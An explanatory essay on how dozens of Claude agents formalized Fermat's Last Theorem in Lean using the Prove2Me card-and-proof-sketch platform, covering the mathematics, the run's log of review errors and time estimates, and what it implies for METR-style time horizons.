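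Kummer's method therefore covers all odd primes up to 31, and the modular method covers all primes from 17 up. The two ranges overlap, and 37 is the smallest exponent for which the Lean proof has to rely on Frey curves. Mathematicians had pushed the older methods much further, but the Lean proof did not need those extensions. Dilcher's 2018 lecture on the theorem lists Kummer's own results for all $p < 100$ and a computation from 1993 that reached 4 million.

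In Anthropic's timeline, Mazur's argument covers $p = 11$ as well as $p \ge 17$, but Buzzard mentions only $p \ge 17$. The table of numerators above supports Anthropic's description, since 11 gives order 5. Buzzard was describing the finished proof, which may use the argument only for $p \ge 17$. Kummer's method covers $p = 11$ in either case, because 11 is regular.

### What Lean lacked and what people had already written

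Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat’s Last Theorem* notes that Mathlib already had the definitions and basic properties of elliptic curves and modular forms before the run. This is roughly where a graduate course on the subject would begin. Claude had to build most of the more advanced objects in the argument. Those in the table come from the list Claude gave in its assessment after the run.

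| Object | What it is | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Modular curves and their Jacobians | curves whose points stand for elliptic curves with extra structure, and the groups attached to them | Mazur's theorem, level lowering, representations of eigenforms |
| Néron models | the best way to extend a curve or Jacobian from the rationals to the whole numbers, so that one can study it modulo every prime | Mazur's theorem, level lowering |
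| Finite flat group schemes | finite groups, such as the points of order $p$, in a form that still makes sense modulo $p$ | Mazur's theorem, conditions on lifts |
| Tate curves | the description of a curve near a bad prime | level lowering |
| Hecke algebras | the rings that Hecke operators generate | Mazur's theorem, $R = T$ |
| Galois representations of eigenforms | the link from modular forms back to matrices | everything after the start at 3 |
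| Deformation rings with Taylor–Wiles patching | the rings that describe lifts, and the limiting argument | $R = T$ |

The Jacobian illustrates why this took so much work. Over the complex numbers, it has a quick definition as a quotient of a vector space by a lattice. But Mazur and Ribet reduce Jacobians modulo primes, which makes no sense for such a quotient. They need the Jacobian as a scheme, which is defined by equations and can be studied over the whole numbers. Peng told the agents that this "sounds high priority", according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

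Constructing the Galois representation of an eigenform requires the Eichler–Shimura congruence, which expresses the Hecke operator $T_\ell$ modulo $\ell$ in terms of Frobenius. The agents split the part they needed into sixteen steps. Buzzard also found that the code develops Fontaine theory, which describes the lifts that behave well at the prime where the lifting takes place.

According to Anthropic, Claude adapted 106 files, with credit, from the Imperial project and from the code of Best and colleagues. These files are a tiny share of the total, but they contribute more than their number suggests. The regular-primes theorem is a complete result, and Buzzard says the proof would have gaps at small exponents without it. The opening reduction follows Imperial's blueprint, and the deformation rings and patching draw in part on Imperial's files.

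Other human work reached the proof through Mathlib and does not appear in the 106 files. For their own theorem, Best and colleagues had formalized discriminants, cyclotomic fields (the number systems obtained by adding $\zeta$ to the rationals) and results on ramification, and had fixed problems in Mathlib's number theory along the way.

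## How the agents divided the work

Claude's first attempts at the proof failed. The agents had some early success, but according to Anthropic's announcement, they quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. On Prove2Me's project page, Chen and colleagues add that agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work. Code from these attempts still makes up about 7% of the finished proof, not counting boilerplate. Those roughly 735,000 lines, out of 10.5 million, are equivalent to about a third of Mathlib.

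The failed attempts almost certainly came before the eleven days. They preceded the switch to Prove2Me, and Anthropic's timeline shows the agents already working on Prove2Me in the early hours of Day 1. The eleven days are therefore the length of the successful run, which could draw on code from the earlier ones. 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news report, places the failed attempts within the eleven days, and the wording of the announcement allows that reading. Anthropic doesn't say how long the failed attempts took or how many tokens they used.

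### Why agents get in each other's way

Chen and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that the obvious way to divide a large Lean proof among agents does not scale. That method is to write the outline in ordinary files, put `sorry` wherever a proof is missing, and have each agent fill some of the gaps.

Editing a file that many others depend on adds compile time. When a file changes, Lean recompiles every file that depends on it, even if the edit touched only a proof. For example, if 500 files relied on a basic lemma about Jacobians, an agent that tidied up the lemma's proof would force all 500 to recompile.

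Agents can also interfere with each other's work. If one agent adds a hypothesis to a lemma, another agent's half-finished proof of a different result may stop compiling. Software teams usually handle this with Git, a system for tracking versions of files, in which each contributor works on a separate copy and then asks to merge the changes. But a maintainer or a coordinating agent has to process these requests, and in earlier projects with many agents the queue became the bottleneck.

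A language model agent can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so over a long job it loses the details of its earlier work. If the only record of the project's state is scattered through the agents' notes, that record gets worse as the project grows.

### Cards and proof-sketches

Prove2Me's solution is to separate each statement from its proof. The unit of work is a card. To create one, an agent submits a description in ordinary language, a list of files to import, and a statement in Lean that ends in `sorry`. The platform compiles the statement against a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib. If it compiles, the card is open for anyone to prove, and from then on nobody can edit the statement. Here is the Lean statement of a made-up card, which claims that 2 divides $n(n+1)$:

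```lean
theorem two_dvd_mul_succ (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
```

To prove a card's statement, an agent submits a separate file containing a theorem called `solution` with exactly the same type, no `sorry` and no new axioms. The platform compiles this file and compares the two types. An agent that thinks the statement is false can instead submit a disproof, a `solution` whose type is the negation of the statement. A card can have several proofs, and each comes with an explanation in ordinary language.

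So far, this is only a notice board for problems. It becomes a way to divide up a large proof because a solution may import other cards, including cards that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a solution a proof-sketch. Suppose a second card claims that 2 divides $n^2 + n$. This sketch proves it from the first card:

```lean
import Mathlib
import Theorems.Thm_two_dvd_mul_succ

theorem solution (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n ^ 2 + n := by
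  have h := two_dvd_mul_succ n
  rwa [show n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) by ring]
```

The line that starts with `have` takes the first card's claim as given. The last line rewrites $n^2 + n$ as $n(n+1)$, which makes the two claims the same. The file contains no `sorry`, although the card it imports does. Lean has checked that if the first statement is true, so is the second. Nobody can edit the statements or the sketch, so this implication is permanent.

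When somebody proves the first card, the platform automatically marks the second as proved too. If a third card has a sketch that relies only on the second, its status changes as well, and so on up to the final goal. (The platform checks each card separately, so "proved" here is a weaker guarantee than a check of the whole proof at once.)

This avoids most of the problems with shared files. A sketch compiles against the statements it imports, not their proofs, so a new proof of one card does not force any other card to recompile. An agent working on a card needs its statement and imports, and can ignore the theorem the card was meant to help prove.

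The cards and sketches together form the dependency graph, which also serves as the project's memory. An agent that has just started, or has forgotten the previous day's work, can get the project's current state from the graph. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), a later post about a second Fermat run, explains that any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and that other agents could query the graph for unproved pieces that were ready to work on.

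The graph must not contain loops. If a sketch for card A imported card B, and a sketch for B imported A, Lean would accept both files because each is a valid implication, but together they would prove neither A nor B. The automatic marking prevents this error. Each card could be marked proved only after the other, so neither would be marked.

Two agents can easily formalize the same lemma in slightly different ways, and a proof that imports one version cannot use the other. To help agents find existing work, Prove2Me lets them search the natural-language descriptions of cards, and agents are told to search before posting a new one. Anthropic credits this search with making the Fermat proof simpler. The search covers cards but not the small lemmas inside a proof file, which is one reason the finished code contains many duplicates.

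Ordinary projects, which the platform calls missions, also have an ordered list of milestones and a discussion channel. The milestones are key statements from the source that a person has checked, so that contributors aim at the same versions of them. Agents use the channel to post progress and lessons learned.

Chen and colleagues designed the platform for the public. Anyone with an AI agent can contribute to a mission, and contributors earn credit when other proofs import their statements. Strangers' agents can't rely on one another's competence or know one another's plans, so the platform doesn't require them to. The Fermat agents were all copies of one model at one company, but an agent that can't see or remember what the others are doing is in much the same position as a stranger's agent.

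### An example: Huang's theorem on the hypercube

The platform paper uses a 2019 theorem by Hao Huang as its running example. The theorem settled the Sensitivity Conjecture, a question in computer science about how strongly a yes-or-no function can depend on single bits of its input.

The $n$-dimensional hypercube has $2^n$ corners, one for each string of $n$ zeros and ones. An edge connects two corners if their strings differ in exactly one place. You can choose half of the corners with no edge between any of them, for example all the strings with an even number of ones. Huang proved that among any $2^{n-1} + 1$ corners, one more than half, at least one is connected to $\sqrt{n}$ or more of the others. For $n = 2$ the hypercube is a square, and of any three corners, one is next to both of the others.

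The proof combines three facts.

1. Define matrices by
$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_n = \begin{pmatrix} A_{n-1} & I \\ I & -A_{n-1} \end{pmatrix}.$$
The matrix $A_n$ has a row and a column for each corner of the hypercube, with $1$ or $-1$ where an edge connects two corners and $0$ elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are $\sqrt{n}$ and $-\sqrt{n}$, each $2^{n-1}$ times. (Multiplying out gives $A_n^2 = nI$, so there are no other eigenvalues, and the diagonal entries add up to zero, so both signs occur equally often.)
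2. Cauchy's interlace theorem concerns a symmetric $N \times N$ matrix from which one keeps only $m$ rows and the same $m$ columns. The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the $(N - m + 1)$-th largest eigenvalue of the original.
3. Take a graph and a symmetric matrix with entries $-1$, $0$ and $1$ that is zero wherever the graph has no edge. Then some vertex has at least as many neighbours as the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

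The smaller matrix keeps only the rows and columns of $A_n$ that belong to the chosen corners. Here $N = 2^n$ and $m = 2^{n-1} + 1$, so $N - m + 1 = 2^{n-1}$. The eigenvalue of $A_n$ at position $2^{n-1}$ is the last one equal to $\sqrt{n}$, so the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least $\sqrt{n}$. By the third fact, some chosen corner then has at least $\sqrt{n}$ chosen neighbours. With one corner fewer, the interlace theorem would give only a lower bound of $-\sqrt{n}$ on the largest eigenvalue, which is useless.

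The goal card on Prove2Me is stated without a square root: some chosen corner has $d$ chosen neighbours with $n \le d^2$. Its proof-sketch imports four cards, one for each of the three facts and a small fourth one relating the entries of $A_n$ to the edges of the hypercube. Once the platform had accepted the sketch, each of the four cards was a separate problem.

The card for the third fact, `max_degree_ge_lambda_max`, does not mention hypercubes at all. Its proof takes an eigenvector $x$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ and looks at the coordinate $x_i$ of largest absolute value. If vertex $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, then

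$$|\lambda|\,|x_i| = \Big|\sum_j A_{ij}x_j\Big| \le d_i\,|x_i|,$$

so $d_i \ge |\lambda|$. An agent can do this without having heard of Huang's theorem. Whoever writes the card, on the other hand, has to think about how the sketch will use it. In this case, the statement allows any rule for which vertices are neighbours, instead of requiring Mathlib's own type of graph, and so the sketch can apply it directly to a set of corners. When agents had proved all four cards, the goal was proved too.

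In another branch of the same mission, one agent proposed a sketch that relied on a card called `gotsman_linial`, presumably after Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial, whose earlier work connects the statement about hypercubes to the original conjecture. A second agent disproved the card, which lacked a boundary condition. The sketch was a valid implication, but its assumption was false, so it could never lead to a proof. Since nobody can edit a card, the first agent posted a new one, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, with the missing condition. The corrected theorem then closed the whole branch.

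### The set-up of the Fermat run

To formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic combined Prove2Me with a harness based on Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic gives the number of agents only as "dozens". The agents wrote the statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They also kept a shared plan, with time estimates such as "days" or "months" for the missing parts.

Before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written. The kernel cannot do this in advance, because it accepts a valid sketch even if the sketch rests on a false card, as in the hypercube mission. Agents could then spend days on the surrounding cards before anyone noticed the mistake. According to Anthropic's timeline, the checks caught several false statements early.

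The agents' six billion output tokens come to about 200,000 for each theorem proved, or about 570 for each line of non-boilerplate code. A line of Lean rarely takes more than a few dozen tokens, so the great majority of the output was reasoning, reviews, messages and abandoned attempts rather than final code.

People supplied the one-line statement of the goal, occasional comments on priorities, and encouragement. In two instructions quoted in the announcement, Peng called the Jacobian a high priority and said to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The human reviewer commented on Mazur's argument only after the agents had finished that part.

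Peng's two quoted instructions show some mathematical judgement, though they contain no mathematical reasoning. Several of the deep steps need Jacobians, and a person who knows the proof can see that a delay there would hold up much of the other work. Anthropic quotes only these two instructions and does not say how many there were in total, so it is hard to tell how much this steering helped.

In November, Martin described the same run as relying on "direction from a researcher", which sounds like more involvement than the "occasional high-level instructions" of the September announcement. The two descriptions are compatible, and Martin had a reason to stress the researcher's role, because the November post was presenting a run that had no researcher directing it. People also made important decisions outside the run when they built the platform and the harness, and when they changed the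 set-up after the first attempts failed. Anthropic's phrase "largely autonomously" is a fair description of the eleven-day run, but not of the whole project.

### What Prove2Me had done before

Between mid-June and the end of July 2026, contributors completed several smaller missions on Prove2Me. Chen and colleagues list four of them alongside a textbook project by Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues, which used a large, centrally run group of agents instead of Prove2Me.

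| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix completion (paper) | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, GPT 5.5 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem (lecture notes) | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 | Fable 5, GPT 5.6-Sol |
| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 | Fable 5, GPT 5.6-Sol |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (textbook) | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 | GPT 5.6-Sol |
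| Algebraic combinatorics (textbook, without Prove2Me) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 | Opus 4.5 |

The $400 and $100,000 figures are for similar amounts of code, but they measure different costs. The larger figure is an estimate of what the computation would cost at metered prices. The smaller figures are the price of consumer subscriptions, about $200 per contributor, regardless of how much computation the agents used. The source texts also differ in difficulty.

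These missions show that a handful of agents on ordinary subscriptions could finish a project of textbook size. Anthropic also reports that agents on three personal Claude subscriptions, collaborating entirely through Prove2Me, took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The Fermat proof is much larger than any of these projects. Even without its boilerplate, it has about 70 times as many lines as the largest mission in the table.

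The Prove2Me missions used newer models than the textbook project did, and they also used a harness designed for many agents. Chen and colleagues note that either difference could explain why so few agents were enough, and that the data cannot show which one does. Finding out would require changing only the harness, which they leave to future work.

### Model or harness?

The same caveat applies to the Fermat proof, although some accounts are much more confident. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind Prove2Me, says the platform "made it possible" for Claude to produce the proof, and takes the result as evidence that agents' environments matter as much as the models. The lab has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* goes further, describing the failed attempts and the successful run as using the same agents and the same weights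 (the numbers that make up a trained model), with the platform as "the only variable".

Anthropic's account doesn't establish this. It does not say that the failed attempts used the same model. Even if they did, the timeline describes the harness as new, the successful run could build on code from the earlier attempts, and the team had seen what went wrong in them. There was also only one successful run, so nobody knows how often the new set-up would have worked.

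There is still good reason to think Prove2Me helped. The first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project, and a dependency graph that any agent can query directly addresses that problem. The same model would plausibly have failed again without some such remedy, though a tool other than Prove2Me may also have worked.

Martin reports that in a second run, in November, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them. They used about two billion output tokens, one-third as many as in the first run, and wrote a proof of a little under two million lines, one-seventh as long as the first. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine with a command line, a file editor, Lean and Mathlib. The agents merged finished proofs into a shared Git repository and used a shared database to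 claim tasks, leave notes and record what they had done. One lead agent assigned work to the other 999. The harness automatically sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going.

A shared repository with a lead agent is close to the arrangement that Chen and colleagues expected to become a bottleneck. Part of their objection was that a public platform can't sustain central coordination, which doesn't apply to a company that runs all the agents itself. Still, the November run shows that a team can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem with general-purpose tools.

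The second formalization took less time and fewer tokens than the first, but it had a large head start. Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones), each with a one-line description. It also gave them the definitions used in these statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 proved lemmas from the first formalization. The agents in the first formalization, in August, began with a one-line goal and had to work out for themselves how to divide the argument into steps and how to define objects such as Jacobians in Lean. Getting those choices right is much of the difficulty of a formalization, so the savings in time and tokens don't measure how much better the newer model is.

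The November run refutes the strongest claim for Prove2Me, that agents cannot produce such a proof without it. It leaves open whether the August model could have done so, because the model, the harness, the number of agents and the starting material all changed between the two runs. Both successful runs had a record outside the agents of which results were finished and which were still open. Prove2Me provided this record in August, and Git and a database provided it in November. My guess is that current models need some such record for a project of this size, and that its exact form matters less. A fair test would run one model from the same starting material several times with Prove2Me and several times without it.

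## The log of the eleven days and what it shows about long-running agents

Anthropic's timeline of the August run dates the main steps of the proof and quotes the agents' reasoning at some of them. The quotations are a tiny sample of a very long log, but they show several mistakes in enough detail to follow. They also help in judging how much an eleven-day success in mathematics reveals about AI systems doing other long jobs with little supervision.

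### From 7 to 17 August

Day 1 of the run was Friday 7 August 2026, and all times below are US Eastern.

| Day | Date | What the agents had finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 August | the existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes, with the density theorem behind it |
| 2 | 8 August | Mazur's theorem for points of order 19; the switch between 3 and 5; about 2,100 theorems in all |
| 5 | 11 August | the part of Mazur's work that the proof needs |
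| 6 | 12 August | more than 10,000 theorems in all |
| 8 | 14 August | the central level-switching step of Ribet's argument |
| 9 | 15 August | the sixteen steps of the Eichler–Shimura congruence, apart from one result they all waited on |
| 11 | 17 August, 11:05 am | the case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem that the proof needs |
| 11 | 17 August, 10:00 pm | level lowering, modularity lifting and Fermat's Last Theorem |

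The agents finished with about 30,300 theorems, an average of almost two a minute. Roughly two-thirds of the total came after the count passed 10,000 on Day 6. Anthropic's chart of the run dips on Day 7 because it counts only theorems that the final statement depends on, and that day the agents rewired part of the dependency graph without losing any work.

The last row of the table shows Ribet's level lowering and modularity lifting, two of the deepest parts of the proof, closing in the same minute as the theorem itself. The agents had already proved pieces of both and written the sketches that connected them to the final goal, but one statement that all of this depended on was still open. When a proof of that statement went through at 10:00 pm, the platform took only seconds to mark everything that depended on it as proved. The dates of the big theorems are therefore a poor guide to when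 the agents did the work on them.

### A lemma that one reviewer approved and another agent refuted

The agents reviewed one another's statements to avoid wasting time on false ones, but sometimes the reviewers were wrong.

At 7:54 am on Day 11, an agent reported that a lemma it had approved earlier that morning was false. The lemma belonged to a part of the proof that uses Cartier modules, which describe certain groups using simpler, linear objects. The agent had, in its own words, "argued instead of computed" one case. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample. Nobody had yet written a proof that relied on the lemma, so the mistake wasted little work.

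Anthropic doesn't quote the lemma or the counterexample, but an excerpt from Day 3 shows how short such a computation can be. Claude was planning a proof about functions that one can write as series in a variable $q$. It had assumed that these series have bounded denominators, meaning that for each series, multiplying by one suitable whole number clears every fraction. Another agent objected, and Claude tested the assumption on $1/(pj+1)$, where $p$ is a prime and $j$ is a standard modular function whose series starts with $1/q$. If $j$ were exactly $1/q$, the result would be

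$$\frac{1}{p/q + 1} = \frac{q}{p + q} = \frac{q}{p} - \frac{q^2}{p^2} + \frac{q^3}{p^3} - \dots$$

The denominators grow without limit, and the other terms of $j$ don't change this. Claude gave up its planned route but noted that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true.

Other reviewers did compute. On Day 2, Claude reviewed the change of variables that the agents used for points of order 19, which has to produce a point on the elliptic curve $y^2 + y = x^3 + x^2 - 9x - 15$. It substituted $x = N/D$ and $y = (S - D^2)/(2D^2)$, where $N$, $D$ and $S$ are expressions in the original variables. Multiplying through by $4D^4$ turns the claim into

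$$S^2 = D\,(4N^3 + 4N^2D - 36ND^2 - 59D^3),$$

which follows from an identity that had already passed a numerical check. The calculation also made clear that the statement needs $D \neq 0$. Claude then tried the known point $(5, 9)$ on the curve, and both sides came to 90.

Claude also checked its work against published theorems. On Day 8, it concluded that a symmetry of a modular curve fixes each supersingular point. This contradicted a proposition in Ribet's 1990 paper, so Claude rechecked its calculation and found that it had missed a twist by Frobenius.

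Agents could also recover quickly once they knew about a mistake. At 10:10 am on Day 9, they found that a statement in one branch of the proof was false as written. They had corrected it and proved the whole branch by 12:54 pm.

### A cancellation on the wrong side

The most instructive mistake in the log dates from 8:25 pm on the last day, about an hour and a half before the end. Claude had approved a lemma stating that two maps are equal if they become equal when each is followed by multiplication by a number $r$.

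The error in this is easiest to see on a circle. Label each position by a number from 0 up to 1, so that going past 1 brings you back to 0, and let the multiplication be doubling. Take the maps

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x + \tfrac12.$$

Doubling the outputs of $f$ and $g$ gives $2x$ and $2x + 1$, which are the same point on the circle. So $f$ and $g$ agree after doubling, although they always send $x$ to opposite points. Doubling can't be undone, because it sends 0 and ½ to the same point.

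If the doubling comes first, it is safe to cancel it. If $f(2x) = g(2x)$ for every $x$, then $f$ and $g$ agree everywhere, because every position on the circle is the double of some position. Multiplication by $r$ on an elliptic curve also reaches every point, but it sends different points to the same point, as doubling does.

Claude had used the rule for when multiplication comes first in a lemma where it came last. The notation makes this mistake easy, because in the part of Lean's language that the agents were using, maps appear in the order they act, whereas in the usual notation $f(g(x))$ the map that acts first is on the inside.

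After another agent objected to the lemma, Claude rechecked its own review and found the error. It then looked for a way to save the lemma. If both maps respect addition, their difference $h$ does too, and it satisfies $r \cdot h = 0$. For the objects in question, this forces $h$ to be zero, so the maps would be equal. But the lemma also covered maps that don't respect addition, such as the shift by ½ above. Claude concluded that the lemma was false as written, that its review contained two errors, and that it had to post a correction promptly.

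At 5:51 pm on the same day, an agent made the same mistake while drafting a different statement. It noticed that it was cancelling on the wrong side and fixed the argument within a few lines. Anthropic doesn't say whether this was the same agent, or whether it happened before or after the false lemma was approved. Either way, Claude could recognize this mistake without help but still let it through in a review.

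### Estimates of weeks that turned into hours

The agents estimated in their shared plan how long the missing parts would take. The timeline gives both an estimate and a finishing time for three of these parts, and all three estimates were far too long.

| Part of the proof | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| the rest of Mazur's argument | 1–3 weeks, on the morning of Day 5 | finished at about 9:40 pm that day |
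| a step in Langlands–Tunnell | weeks | finished in 2 hours 16 minutes on Day 10 |
| Ribet's level lowering | months, on Day 4 | finished on Day 11 |

The Langlands–Tunnell step concerned a distinguished vector, called a new vector, in certain infinite-dimensional representations. One agent handed the step to another at noon on Day 10. At 2:16 pm the platform accepted the second agent's 7,300-line proof on the first try, and a card that depended on it closed four minutes later.

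In a written update, the agent explained that it was fast because a proof it had written on Friday already contained the hard representation theory "in disguise". Most of the difficult work was therefore two days old, and the 2 hours and 16 minutes include only the time it took to notice this and finish the step.

The log's estimates of "weeks" or "months" are also unreliable as a measure of the human labour that the agents replaced. The model may have learned how long mathematics takes from texts about people, for whom weeks might have been about right. Even the revised estimate for Mazur's argument, "days to ≈a week", came only about six hours before the agents finished.

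Estimates were more useful when they covered what a statement depended on. Late on Day 4, Claude checked a lemma that another agent had estimated would take a few days. It saw that the suggested proof used Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. Claude looked for a shortcut by examining the discriminant of the Frey curve at the prime 2. It found one for the Frey curve, but not for semistable curves in general, which the lemma covered. An agent that started on the lemma with only the original estimate might not have discovered the problem until much later.

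### "Proved", pending a recheck

When the platform marked the theorem as proved, the agents wrote excited messages, and several called the moment historic. They were also cautious about the mark. One added "(modulo re-check)". Another, which saw the status nineteen minutes after the close, decided to query the platform again before reporting it.

The caution was justified because Prove2Me checks cards one at a time, and nobody had yet checked the whole proof. At 10:25 pm a team member asked excitedly in the chat whether the entire theorem was now formalized. An agent decided to explain in its reply what had passed a check, what had not, and which statement the mark referred to, so that colleagues wouldn't claim too much.

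In an update at about the same time, Claude listed the remaining checks. The team would download every card and recompile it outside the platform, compare each proof's type with its card, confirm the axioms, and check that the dependency graph had no loops. Claude rejected "FLT is formalized" as premature and wrote that, until these checks were done, the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

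This is a good example of an AI system resisting an overstatement that its listener plainly wanted to hear. But the excerpts don't show that the agents came up with the safeguard themselves. Within two minutes of the close, one of them called the independent recheck the "acceptance test", so it was probably already planned. Anthropic doesn't say who planned it. The agents may have been following a rule, but following a rule when it is inconvenient still has some value.

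### What the excerpts leave out

The full log of the run is not public, but Anthropic published just under forty passages from it. They total roughly ten thousand tokens, out of about six billion the agents produced. Eleven of the passages are from the 45 minutes after the agents finished the proof.

Claude chose most of the passages. The aim was to cover important moments and places where its reaction was notable, so they are not a representative sample of the agents' work. Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in them. Readers can check some of it by hand, including the calculations above, but many passages refer to cards by codes and private labels that mean little without the rest of the log.

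Anthropic doesn't give the numbers that matter most for judging the reviews: how many false statements the agents wrote, how many of those the reviewers approved, and how long the team worked around the worst one before noticing. Somebody eventually found every mistake in the excerpts, but that is partly because a mistake nobody recognized could hardly have been included.

Readers also can't follow one agent through the run, because Anthropic replaced the agents' working names with descriptions such as "another agent". The published code lacks the agents' notes, which Anthropic removed before release because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. These gaps limit what anyone outside Anthropic can learn about how the agents behaved over many days, but they don't affect the correctness of the proof, which rests on the code and the checks.

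### Eleven days and the length of a task

The eleven days are the time from the start of the run to its end. During that time, dozens of agents worked in parallel on pieces of the proof.

The run lasted about 260 hours. If "dozens" means between 24 and 99 agents, and all of them worked the whole time, then each proved theorem took roughly 12 to 51 minutes of one agent's time on average, including reviews, planning and dead ends. Some pieces were much larger than average, like the 7,300-line proof. That episode is also the clearest sign of continuity from one day to another, but the agent may have found its Friday proof in the project's records, so it may not have worked without interruption since then.

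Researchers usually describe how long a job an AI system can handle by its time horizon. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measure works.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score.
2. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their times when they succeed. For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
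3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this chance is one half.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time $t$, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $h = 40$ hours and $\beta = 1$, for example, the agent would succeed on half of the 40-hour tasks and on 80% of the 10-hour ones.

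A time horizon measures difficulty in human time. METR stresses that it isn't how long an agent can run by itself, and that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times are for people new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's newest results for public models. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. METR had to add much longer tasks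 to measure these models. It had called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on the previous set, and had noted in January that few tasks remained that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026).

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of one working week could become about two working days or more than eleven.

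The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

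The Fermat run does not show that Claude has a time horizon of years, even though people expected the formalization to take that long. A time horizon depends on success rates over many tasks, and this was one task, which the agents finished after an unknown number of failed attempts. Nobody has measured how long people would need to write the same proof. The horizons also describe an agent working on METR's tasks in a standard set-up, whereas the Fermat run used a large team and a platform built for formalization.

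It is also unclear whether the proof counts as one long task. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel without talking to each other. The Fermat proof falls somewhere between that and a single long task. Once the 29,511 statements existed, agents could prove each one with little knowledge of the rest. But the agents first had to find statements that were true, provable and sufficient for the theorem. That was a long task in METR's sense, in which later decisions depended on what had failed before. Nothing in the log shows how long that part would take a person.

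### What might carry over to other work

Much of what the agents did has little to do with number theory, which is the strongest reason to expect similar results elsewhere. They split a vague, enormous goal into parts, changed plans when a part turned out to be false or too hard, and used one another's results.

Some of the plans in the log required judgement about how much work a proof would take. On Day 9, Claude had a plan for showing that the order $n$ of a certain finite group divides a number $m$, but then saw a more elegant argument. A suitable function has $m$ zeros on a circle, counted with repetitions. The group permutes these zeros, and no element except the identity fixes any of them, so they fall into sets of $n$, and $n$ divides $m$. Claude checked that the argument still works when zeros are repeated, but went back to its original plan because the exact count of zeros needed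 machinery that the project didn't yet have. A day later, an agent replaced a hard statement about modular curves near their cusps with an algebraic version whose proof could use results that were already finished.

The team could also carry out a long argument that no single agent knew in full. About five hours after the agents had finished Mazur's part, Claude had to reread the statements to learn which of Mazur's arguments they had followed. The shared record made up for each agent's limited memory, which is encouraging for long-running AI systems. Martin's second run in November suggests that the success was not just luck with one set-up, although those agents started with a good deal of help.

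The agents, however, knew that the theorem was true and had a published route to its proof. When they got stuck, they could try to remember how the literature handled the same point, and when a calculation disagreed with Ribet, they had good reason to suspect the calculation. Researchers working on an open problem have no such guide once they go beyond known results. This limits what we can learn from the Fermat run, but it does not mean that AI can only formalize known proofs. Anthropic contrasts the formalization with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which did produce new mathematics.

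The exact checker is a bigger obstacle to generalizing. On the last day alone, the excerpts include two false lemmas that Claude had approved. If reviewers let through only one false statement in a thousand, a project with 30,000 statements would contain about thirty false ones, and a single one can be enough to ruin a proof. The kernel ensured that the finished proof contained none, however careless the reviewers had been. Most other work has no such checker, so an approval like the one Claude regretted at 8:25 pm would stand until somebody objected.

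Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They accept that progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid. To test performance on open-ended tasks, they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Like the Fermat run, this research requires agents to plan, use tools and keep track of a long project, but nothing rejects each bad step as they take it.

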